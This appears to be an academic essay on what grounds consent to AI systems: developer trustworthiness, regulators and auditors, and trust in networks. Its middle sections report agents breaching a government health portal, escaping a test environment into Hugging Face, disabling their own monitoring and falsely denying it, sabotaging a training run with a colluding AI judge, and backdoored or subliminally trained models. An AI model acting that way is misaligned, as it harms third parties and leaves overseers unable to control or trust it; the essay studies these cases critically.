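In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), the philosopher Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, a definition that doesn't depend on feelings. Lewendon-Evans, in a review also titled *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her as saying that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Many commitments are implicit. For example, a clinic that takes a patient's history has committed itself to confidentiality even if nobody mentions it.

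Motives don't matter on this account. According to the abstract of Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness*, a person can be trustworthy whatever her reasons for keeping her commitments. This makes the account suited to judging companies, because outsiders can sometimes tell whether a company kept its word but rarely whether it meant well. Potter's employer would count as trustworthy insofar as he kept his commitments. So would Nolla, even if it obeyed the terms of its agreement with Utah only because the state can end the pilot.

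Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks Hawley goes too far here. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else. She did what she promised you, but this is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett says that when we trust someone, we expect the commitment itself to motivate them. For consent, motive matters mainly because it helps predict what a company will do when circumstances change. A company that keeps its word only because the state monitors it may stop when the monitoring ends, so its customers depend on the state as well.

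Hawley (2017), in *Trustworthy groups and organisations*, doubted that trustworthiness extends to companies, arguing that the difference between being trustworthy and merely reliable matters less for collectives than for individuals. One of her reasons, as Bennett reconstructs it, was that resentment and similar attitudes are not really appropriate toward groups. Bennett largely accepts this but thinks that the distinction survives without resentment. For instance, a corrupt politician may rely on his country's anti-corruption agencies to fail, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them.

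Bennett thinks a group can be a proper object of trust if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. Companies qualify, since they sign contracts, organize their work to fulfill them, and sometimes change their plans when customers object. He adds that trusting a group is not always the same as trusting its members. A dysfunctional organization can thwart the admirable people it employs. A patient who learned that Nolla's engineers were honest would still need to know whether they could stop a release that worried them.

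For Hawley, too, good intentions are not enough, because a person can become untrustworthy by taking on too many commitments or commitments that are too hard to meet. A company that promised its software worked on every skin type after testing it on only three would be at fault, even if it sincerely believed the promise.

A company can avoid breaking commitments by making hardly any, which is a problem for Hawley's standard. If its terms said that the software might do anything and that the company promised nothing, it could have a perfect record by that standard and still give the patient no reason to consent. Hawley partly answers this with what she calls meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on further commitments. People acquire them through work and friendship, and asking a patient for permission to treat her face plausibly creates several.

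### What a user needs the developer to do

The patient depends on the developer to set the system's aims in her favor. She also needs the developer to test the system on cases like hers before offering it to her, and to report unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. If something goes wrong later, the developer must tell the people affected soon enough for them to act. When it updates the software, it must either keep it substantially the same as what she consented to or ask for her consent again.

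These tasks depend on one another. Honest test results help little if an untested update has since replaced the software, and careful updates help little if the company's aim was wrong from the start. Different companies may also be responsible for different tasks. If a clinic's app runs on a model that another company trained, the clinic can promise to report its own patients' complaints, but it may not learn of a change to the model until its patients do.

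Having an expert read the program would not be enough to free her from this dependence. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run and few people can follow. Thompson described altering a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it made that program also accept a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the password program's source code would find nothing wrong.

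A suspicious reader could still find the trick in the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second one. Compilers are usually compiled by an earlier version of themselves, so he made his compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both tricks into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source. The source code was now clean, but every compiler built from it would keep producing the secret password.

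Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects users from untrusted code. They could examine the machine code instead, but they would then have to trust whoever wrote the tools for examining it. David A. Wheeler later developed a partial defense, which rebuilds the suspect compiler with the help of an independent one and checks whether the results match exactly. Users who do this need to trust the original author much less, but they still have to assume that the independent compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

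The argument also applies to trained models, and in one respect it is stronger for them, because a model's training code reveals less about how the model will behave than a traditional program's source code does about the program. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier, so that anyone with a secret key can change its output by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only runs the classifier will find the backdoor. For some kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it either.

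Thompson's self-copying trick also has a loose counterpart in language models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences developed a stronger preference for owls, though the numbers had no visible connection to them. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model and generally disappeared otherwise. A developer that trains new models on the output of old ones could therefore pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the data. Wheeler's defense is hard to apply here, since retraining a large model is expensive and seldom produces exactly the same numbers inside the model.

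Thompson had to plant his password, so an honest compiler author could truthfully say that she had planted nothing, but a model can acquire a harmful trait without anyone intending it. Thompson's argument thus shows why a person giving consent needs the developer to be honest, but it doesn't show that this honesty will protect that person.

### How candid developers have been

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is a useful test of this view because the company published a good deal and outsiders uncovered some of what it had not. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On September 16, OpenAI released six reports of misbehavior, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI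 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It promised to track such misbehavior more closely (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*) and was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

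The framework followed the Reuters story by about two weeks. A company probably can't build one that quickly, so the timing does not prove that the press forced it to act. Counts of published incidents can also mislead users who compare companies. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and publishes 19, while another has 40 and publishes two. Someone who chose the company with the shorter list would choose the one with twice as many incidents and far less candor. If users routinely choose this way, honest companies will lose users to less honest ones.

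The breach of an Australian government website that June shows why delay matters. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the breach happened while the company was evaluating its models' performance. OpenAI informed the government on September 10, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later. He complained, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it and had alerted the government through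 a public inbox.

OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate data and file names, not patient records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also says that nobody's individual medical data was accessed, and he calls the impact "relatively minor". But he calls the delay utterly unacceptable and says that a taskforce will investigate whether the breach was illegal. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

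How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when it noticed the breach. If it knew in June, it withheld information it owed the Australian government. If it found out only in September, it had been running agents that could enter a government system without its noticing for months. That would be a failure of competence, which by Hawley's standard can also be a failure of trustworthiness. In either case, people who gave OpenAI's agents access to their accounts that summer did so without knowing about the breach, which might have changed their minds. Those agents may not have been the model that breached the portal, but the breach was evidence of how well the company controlled its models.

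A patient also depends on people inside the company who are willing to raise problems. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says they broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

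An outsider cannot settle who is right. Companies have to protect some information, including their users' data, and an employee who leaks it may harm the people he means to help. But the researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could be true even if OpenAI's account of the firings is entirely correct. If staff become more cautious about reporting problems, the company's later disclosures will be less complete, and its users won't be able to tell.

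Individual episodes may be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare companies' promises with their conduct more systematically. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onward into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

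The method comes close to Hawley's definition but does not quite apply it, because a company that guarded its weights well and published nothing about it would score zero without having broken its commitment. A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because publishing policies evidently does not guarantee prompt disclosure of incidents. The top-scoring company took until September 2026 to tell Australia about the breach in June. Prompt disclosure is more useful than published policies to someone deciding whether to consent, because it shows whether a company is honest when honesty is against its interests.

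### When an honest developer does not know

The main objection to resting consent on the developer's trustworthiness is that its honesty may give patients little assurance. Tests can miss serious faults, so a sincere company might tell a patient that its system is safe and be wrong. Hawley's emphasis on competence strengthens the objection, since it implies that a developer that cannot predict its model's behavior should not make promises about it.

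A defender of the view can reply that an honest developer can admit what it doesn't know. People validly consent to things whose results nobody knows, such as the first human trial of a drug, if the researchers tell them so. OpenAI made a similar admission in October, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

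That admission is useful because it is specific. A customer learns from it which kind of instruction an agent might stretch, and that she shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. She learns almost nothing from a notice that AI can make mistakes, because that is equally true of a system that fails once a year and one that fails every day. A developer admitting ignorance should therefore say roughly where its knowledge stops. For example, Nolla could say that it tested its software on 2,000 faces, only 40 of which had very dark skin, and that it does not know how often the software errs on such skin. A patient with very dark skin could then decide whether to go ahead.

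Such an admission must also reach the people asked to consent. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. It said both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

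These doubts concern models that the public cannot yet use, so they don't show that anyone's existing consent is invalid. They do suggest that the people best placed to judge a model may be less confident in it than its eventual customers will be. If one of these models goes on sale, a consent screen that describes it as thoroughly tested and omits the doubts could mislead customers even if every sentence is accurate. Employees can be wrong, and a company need not publish every private worry. But before giving a model access to her accounts, a reasonable customer would want to know if many of the company's own experts doubted that it could control the model at all.

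A developer still has duties after admitting ignorance. Hawley observes that trustworthiness usually discourages people from taking on new commitments, and a company that cannot say what its model will do has a reason to offer less. It could limit the model to drafting emails that the user sends herself, or wait before releasing it. People who would have benefited must then do without, which Hawley acknowledges as a general drawback of being careful about promises.

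A developer's candor toward its customers doesn't help people who were never asked for consent. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had not agreed to let an experimental agent into its files, and a frank warning to OpenAI's subscribers would not have released OpenAI from any duty to the agency. For the subscribers, candor can turn a bet on the system's safety into a knowing acceptance of risk, if the company is truthful about how much it doesn't know. They have somewhat more reason to believe an admission that hurts sales than a claim that increases them. But a company can admit to small problems to seem honest about large ones, and customers who have only its word can't tell whether it is doing so.

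## The view that regulators and auditors back consent

A customer who has only a company's word is better off if somebody else can inspect the company and punish it for lying. For example, a woman might let an electrician into her house because he has a license. She gives her permission to the electrician, but she trusts the licensing board, even though she has probably never met anyone from it. On the view that regulators and auditors back consent, most people who authorize an AI system are in much the same position.

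### Trust in rules and their enforcement

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the usual models of trust in AI don't fit ordinary citizens, who encounter many AI systems. These models describe a user who meets one identifiable system, forms a belief about its ability and good faith, decides to accept the risk and then acts. An ordinary citizen has neither the expertise to form that belief nor the time to keep it current for every system she encounters, and she often doesn't know that she has encountered one. She can't weigh risks she doesn't understand, and often she has no decision to make because her bank or employer has already adopted the system.

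Their solution draws on sociology. People cannot vet every doctor or bank either, so they trust that the surrounding system has ways of keeping them honest. Knowles and Richards call the equivalent "AI-as-an-institution". It consists of the rules that companies making or using AI must follow and the means of enforcing them, and they insist that it is distinct from the companies themselves. A person could therefore distrust every AI company and still have good grounds for using their products, just as a diner who thinks restaurant owners are careless may eat out because inspectors close dirty kitchens. If companies release untrustworthy systems, Knowles and Richards count that as the institution's failure to regulate them.

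Such an institution needs norms that it visibly upholds and enough power to act against anyone who breaks them. It also needs signs that people recognize, as patients recognize a doctor's white coat. For AI, expert auditors would examine each system's documentation, and decisions about which systems are acceptable would accumulate, much like case law. The public would only need to know that someone qualified had read the documents and had the authority to act. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a system's inner workings to the public would damage trust, because it implies that people ought to check for themselves.

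A layperson can judge a regulator's technical work no better than a developer's, but she has far fewer regulators than products to judge. Enforcement is also more public than accuracy, so anyone can find out whether a regulator has ever taken a product off the market. This is weak evidence, because a regulator that has never done so may be lax or may oversee careful companies, but a person without expertise can use it.

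Knowles and Richards wrote about people who are subject to AI without choosing it, whereas consent requires a choice. The Utah patient knows that the app is software and can close it. Their point about the number of AI systems still applies to her, because she might spend an evening investigating Nolla but could not do the same for every system she is asked to consent to. They also warn that companies might turn AI documentation into another set of terms and conditions, so a link to an audit report above the "agree" button would not satisfy Knowles and Richards.

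In 2021, Knowles and Richards thought that the necessary rules and enforcement did not yet exist, and concluded that the public had good reason not to trust AI. Anyone who uses their argument to back consent today must show that those rules and that enforcement now exist.

Even a well-designed institution sets one standard for everybody. A regulator might reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that an acne cream leaves a lasting mark, but an actor whose living depends on her face might not. She can learn from the regulator's approval only that the risk is acceptable for patients in general, so to consent well, she also needs to know roughly what the risk is.

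### What deters a person but not a program

A patient can sensibly let a surgeon operate on her partly because a reckless surgeon may lose her license. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that nothing comparable restrains an AI agent. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that shows the physics going wrong. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows that colleagues may find out and that her career would suffer.

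The agent has no career to lose, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, DeBardeleben regards this as engineering feedback, not as a penalty that influenced the agent's choice. Even an agent that perfectly predicts the results of its actions has no future of its own to protect. The people and organizations around it bear the consequences, a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry. Developers could try to give AI systems a stake in their own survival, but he points out that such systems might resist shutdown or hide their defects.

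In Utah, a physician can be deterred, because each prescription relies on a physician's license. The fear of losing that license can make the physician careful about how Nolla runs the program. But in the pilot's last stage, when doctors check few prescriptions, that fear doesn't affect the software when it picks a cream.

Bryson's example of carmakers suggests that the law can hold the people behind a machine responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that liability only settles who pays after a failure, so something else has to prevent the bad action. He therefore wants organizations to turn their liability into controls. For example, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves it, sensitive actions should wait for separate approval, and people should be able to undo mistakes. How much control a system needs depends on what it can change, so a program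 that only summarizes logs needs little.

He admits that a reviewer can share the agent's blind spots. In Anthropic's simulated experiments, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage. So a second check can add much less than it seems to.

DeBardeleben's argument supports regulators and auditors less directly than it might appear to. His institution is mostly the organization that runs the system, which Knowles and Richards exclude from theirs. A laboratory could install every control on his list without a regulator. Overseers matter because controls cost money and slow work down, so a company has a reason to skip them unless an outsider requires them and checks.

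One of his examples is an intrusion in July 2026, when an agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking and had made it less likely to refuse, relying on the test environment to contain it. An outside overseer might have demanded a stronger barrier before the test. But the agent got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, which the overseer could easily have missed too.

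### What overseers can vouch for today

Private evaluators whom the leading developers let in have the closest outside view of those companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

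OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI says that it has supported independent evaluations as a supplement to its own since the launch of GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 these covered deception and the subversion of oversight, among other risks.

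A right to redact could let a company remove the finding its users most need. METR's practice is a partial remedy. In a pilot exercise that METR ran in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and tries to indicate which conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

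In these reviews, someone who has seen the hidden material tells readers whether it would change the conclusion. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less to gain from concealment than the company does. Delays are harder to remedy. If 50,000 people sign up for a product each month and the developer gets a two-month delay, 100,000 people will have consented before the finding appears.

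These reviews mostly concern severe risks, such as whether a model could sabotage its developer's work. They don't measure how often an agent will pay the wrong bill. A customer who hears that "independent experts evaluated the model" may take it as assurance about her own task, which the experts probably never examined.

Governments have begun to ask for audits too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so a company may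 have an auditor for a month before the auditor has minimum standards to apply. That gap may be harmless, since a serious audit takes longer than a month to set up. The greater limitation for most consumers is that the many smaller companies that build products on these firms' models, or train their own as Nolla does, have not made these commitments.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it leaves much of the checking to companies. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. For biometric systems, it may do this only if it has fully applied the relevant EU standards or specifications. Otherwise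 it must go to a notified body, an independent organization approved by a national authority. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws generally follows the assessment procedure in those laws, which may involve a notified body.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even after those dates, only the provider will usually have assessed the software that ranks a job applicant. Its assessment is better than an ordinary promise, because the provider must keep records that authorities can demand and faces fines if it breaks the rules. But it is close to the self-certification that Knowles and Richards thought could not earn public trust.

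Medicine offers better evidence of what an approval is worth, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been authorizing AI devices for years. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, examined 521 authorizations for evidence that someone had tested the device on real patient data. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (about 43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomized trial. Companies can bring many medical devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new trial.

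*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorized devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation.

The 6% figure is hard to interpret, because a recall shows that a device had a fault but also that someone noticed and acted, which is what overseers are for. The other 94% may be sound, or some may have faults that nobody has looked for. The findings on validation matter more for consent. A patient who hears that the FDA has authorized a device will naturally assume that someone has tested it on people like her, but for about two devices in five she could not have found published evidence of such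 testing.

### Whether trust in institutions carries over to AI

If people's trust in AI rests on the institutions around it, those who trust institutions more should also trust AI more. Surveys give this some support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Trust in AI technologies correlated at 0.62 with trust in governments, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers combined the question about trust in governments with two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. So trust in AI was apparently connected more closely with general trust in governments than with a belief that governments can control AI.

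Trust in AI companies correlated slightly more strongly with trust in AI, at 0.67, but trust in governments and trust in AI companies were also correlated, at 0.68. Some people may be more trusting in general, which would produce these correlations even if nobody's trust in AI depended on a regulator.

A much larger survey complicates this pattern. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who said whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity. The strongest predictor of a favorable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. Confidence in institutions was not a consistent predictor. In the model that pooled all the countries, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could even raise the predicted chance of an unfavorable answer.

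Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views of AI. The group most favorable to AI, at 62%, had relatively weak confidence in institutions. Yet within that group, people who thought institutions more competent and honest were more likely to favor AI. Differences of this kind deserve caution because they mostly did not hold up when the researchers regrouped the respondents. To explain such mixed results, the researchers suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, and others because they distrust human institutions and hope that machines will do better. A regulator's approval might not reassure the second group. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, and an opinion about AI's effect on humanity differs from a willingness to let it choose one's medicine.

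Professionals who use AI give more specific answers. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had worked with AI. Sixteen said the institution behind a system affected their trust, and they tended to prefer universities and hospitals to private companies. Official European certification and endorsement by a major radiological society raised trust further. But the sixteen were talking mainly about who had made the system, so their answers are at least as much evidence for the developer's importance as for the overseers'. Seventeen cited accuracy and reliability as reasons for trust, and two said a good reputation might persuade them to try a system but not to keep using it.

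The radiologists also disagreed about consent. Ten thought that patients should know about the AI and be able to consent. Five thought that patients did not need to be told as long as a radiologist reviewed the results, since patients are not told about other image processing either. In effect, those five treated their own oversight as a replacement for the patient's consent, rather than just a reason to give it. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that heavy workloads could make such reviews superficial, especially when the system seems reliable. The radiologists in the sample were too few and too interested in AI to represent radiologists generally.

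All three studies measure trust, not warrant. They can show whom people trust and perhaps why, but not whether they are right to.

### Evidence that a layperson can use

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the same point about opinion polls in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Advertisers like to suggest that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and she replied that "they jolly well can". She said that audit is worth having only if it supports trustworthiness and helps people recognize it, and that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are worse than useless.

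She thought that audit and similar systems of accountability give institutions a reason to behave well, because bad behavior has consequences, and give non-experts evidence about whom to trust. A system can do one of these and fail at the other. Her medical example is the informed-consent form, which doctors are required to give patients even though many patients cannot follow it. A simple and honest account of the treatment would help a patient more and might earn more trust, but it would not meet the required standard. The form protects the hospital from liability and replaces an explanation the patient could have used.

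Something similar could easily happen with AI. A company with an audit certificate might think it no longer needs to tell customers how often its system fails. Customers would then lose a figure that some of them could use, and get a certificate whose scope hardly any of them know. Audits can also distort the work. O'Neill complained of people who watch "the boxes and not the patient". Similarly, a developer whose certificate depends on a particular test has a reason to train its system for that test.

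O'Neill supported her case by observing that public trust in institutions had generally declined over decades in which accountability grew stricter. This is the weakest part of the lecture because, by her own argument, polls are poor evidence of trustworthiness. The institutions may have improved while their reputations fell. Audits could also lower trust for good reason by exposing scandals.

O'Neill's objection is serious for Knowles and Richards, who would leave the evidence to experts. She insisted that one cannot provide audit for the professionals and public relations for everybody else. But the disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the evidence people need is mostly not about how the software works. Knowles and Richards want regulators to explain what they control for and to announce when they find and stop a harmful system, and an ordinary person can follow both. A Utah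 patient could make good use of a one-screen notice that physicians had reviewed 500 prescriptions and changed 18, that two patients had bad reactions, and that the state had checked these numbers against the records. O'Neill called for "more intelligent accountability" without going into the details, but she seems to have meant something like this notice.

### Approvals that come apart from what they stand for

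Even a certificate that everyone understands is only a sign of trustworthiness. Harvey and Laurie (2024), in *Proxies of Trustworthiness*, studied the signs that medical researchers use to show that people can trust them, including consent procedures, promises of anonymity and accountability mechanisms. They call these signs proxies because they encourage people to treat the researchers as if they were trustworthy. A con artist can be very good at producing such signs, and so can a company that deceives its certifier, as a French maker of breast implants did.

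A proxy can also become outdated even if everyone is honest. Volunteers agree to a study as the researchers describe it, and the plan later changes. The researchers can't always go back to every volunteer, so an ethics committee reviews the change instead. Harvey and Laurie accept that this can be legitimate, but the committee's approval is no longer connected with what the volunteers agreed to. AI systems change more often than most studies do, so a regulator's approval, like a track record, may apply to software that patients no longer use.

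Their list of proxies includes consent itself, which risks circular reasoning. A patient may take Nolla's careful consent screen as a sign that Nolla is respectable and consent for that reason, so the trust that was supposed to justify the consent would come from the consent screen. Outside oversight can prevent this, but only if the patient's belief in it comes from somewhere other than the company's own screens.

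In reply, Harvey and Laurie defend trust in institutions. After a scandal, a person who keeps trusting the researchers who deceived her has misplaced her trust, but her trust in the system as a whole is arguably sound, provided the system finds the wrongdoers and holds them to account. A regulator can then be trustworthy despite an occasional bad approval, just as a good doctor can occasionally make a wrong diagnosis.

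This seems right about trust in a system, but it gives limited help with consent. The patient permits a particular company to treat her face today. Confidence that the state would eventually catch a dishonest company gives her reason to expect fewer of them, which is worth something to her before she taps, but it doesn't make this company honest. The reply also depends on what share of dishonest companies the system catches, and nobody can know that from the cases it has caught.

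### Capture and lack of capacity

Regulators and auditors can also fail by coming to serve the companies they oversee, which political scientists call capture. This can happen without bribes, because the companies often have the best experts and most of the information. A regulator may end up relying on them to do its checking, as the US aviation authority did when it left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a company's permission has a reason not to offend it. METR, for instance, could lose much of its insight into Anthropic if Anthropic withdrew that access.

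Defenders of oversight can answer that capture is a matter of degree and depends partly on the terms of access. An evaluator that the company cannot veto, and that may say when redactions hide something important, can make it embarrassing for the company to dismiss it. Knowles and Richards add that people trust power more when the system itself checks it than when they must hope that those who hold it have good character. In practice, this would require someone to audit the auditors and a law giving auditors access that no company can withdraw. Neither the Anthropic arrangement nor the voluntary Accord goes that far.

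Lack of capacity may be the harder problem, because honest overseers face it too. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins by its own models covered about 481 million transcripts. If METR's six staff members each read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, they would need more than 600 years to finish.

Auditors don't check everything. Tax authorities examine a small fraction of returns, and many people still pay what they owe because they don't know whose return will be next. Similarly, if a developer would gain $1 million by hiding a fault and has a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty above $20 million makes the expected loss larger than the gain. An overseer with few staff can therefore keep companies fairly honest if the penalties are large and certain enough. Where commitments are voluntary, the penalty may be little more than bad publicity, which a company can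 weigh against the gain.

Spot checks of this kind deter people who fear being caught. They do much less about a fault that nobody at the company knows of, since there is nobody to deter. If DeBardeleben is right, they don't deter the AI system at all. To find unknown faults, overseers have to examine what the system did, and for this they depend on records that the developer's own software made and, at this scale, on other AI systems to search them.

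## The view that all three are needed, and how their support combines

Regulators who search a developer's records depend on the developer, which learns what its system does mainly by testing it. Since none of the three can easily support a patient's trust alone, several philosophers have proposed that she should trust the whole arrangement of system, developer and regulator.

### Trust in a network

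Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, replies to Simion and Kelp, who think software can be trustworthy without a mind. Song holds that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which today's software lacks. But software reaches people as part of a network that also includes its designers, the company, and social and legal institutions, and the people in that network can have goodwill. She proposes that AI is trustworthy when the technology is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. The acne patient could then trust Nolla Derm as a service, even though the classifier inside it is reliable but not trustworthy in itself.

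Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, also describe AI as a complex system embedded in an institution. They think earlier accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes it meaningless to call AI trustworthy, or reduce it to reliability, which does not distinguish a trustworthy system from a reliable tool such as a hammer. People call institutions trustworthy even though they are neither persons nor tools, so Purves and colleagues judge AI as they would an institution. To be trustworthy, an AI system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts about the decision, and publicly provide evidence that it does both.

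The demand for public evidence goes beyond the usual meaning of trustworthiness, which a company can have even if nobody knows it. For consent this makes little practical difference, because a patient needs both a good service and grounds for thinking it good. A more serious limit is that Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment. That includes the acne app, which decides who gets a cream and who must see a doctor, but not an assistant that answers its owner's mail, though she may give it much wider permission.

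Kelp and Simion argued against Song that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even if everyone in the network means well and every machine works. Suppose that Nolla had trained its software on photographs from clinics that few dark-skinned patients could afford, and that the state had tested it on photographs from the same clinics. Nobody would have acted in bad faith, but the software would work less well for dark-skinned patients. Song could reply that the software is then unreliable for them, so the network fails her test.

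That reply works when the fault lies inside one part of the network, but not when it lies between the parts. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the example of an office that lets someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment, so two permissible steps can form a forbidden sequence. Similarly, Nolla might assume that the state will announce a change to the software while the state assumes that Nolla will, and the patient hears from neither. Trustworthy parts are therefore not enough unless somebody is also responsible for the gaps between them.

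### Whether every link must hold

Song's proposal has a strict version and a compensating one. In the strict version, the system, the developer and the regulator must all be trustworthy, and the patient loses the grounds for consent if any one of them is not. In the compensating version, greater trustworthiness in one can make up for less in another.

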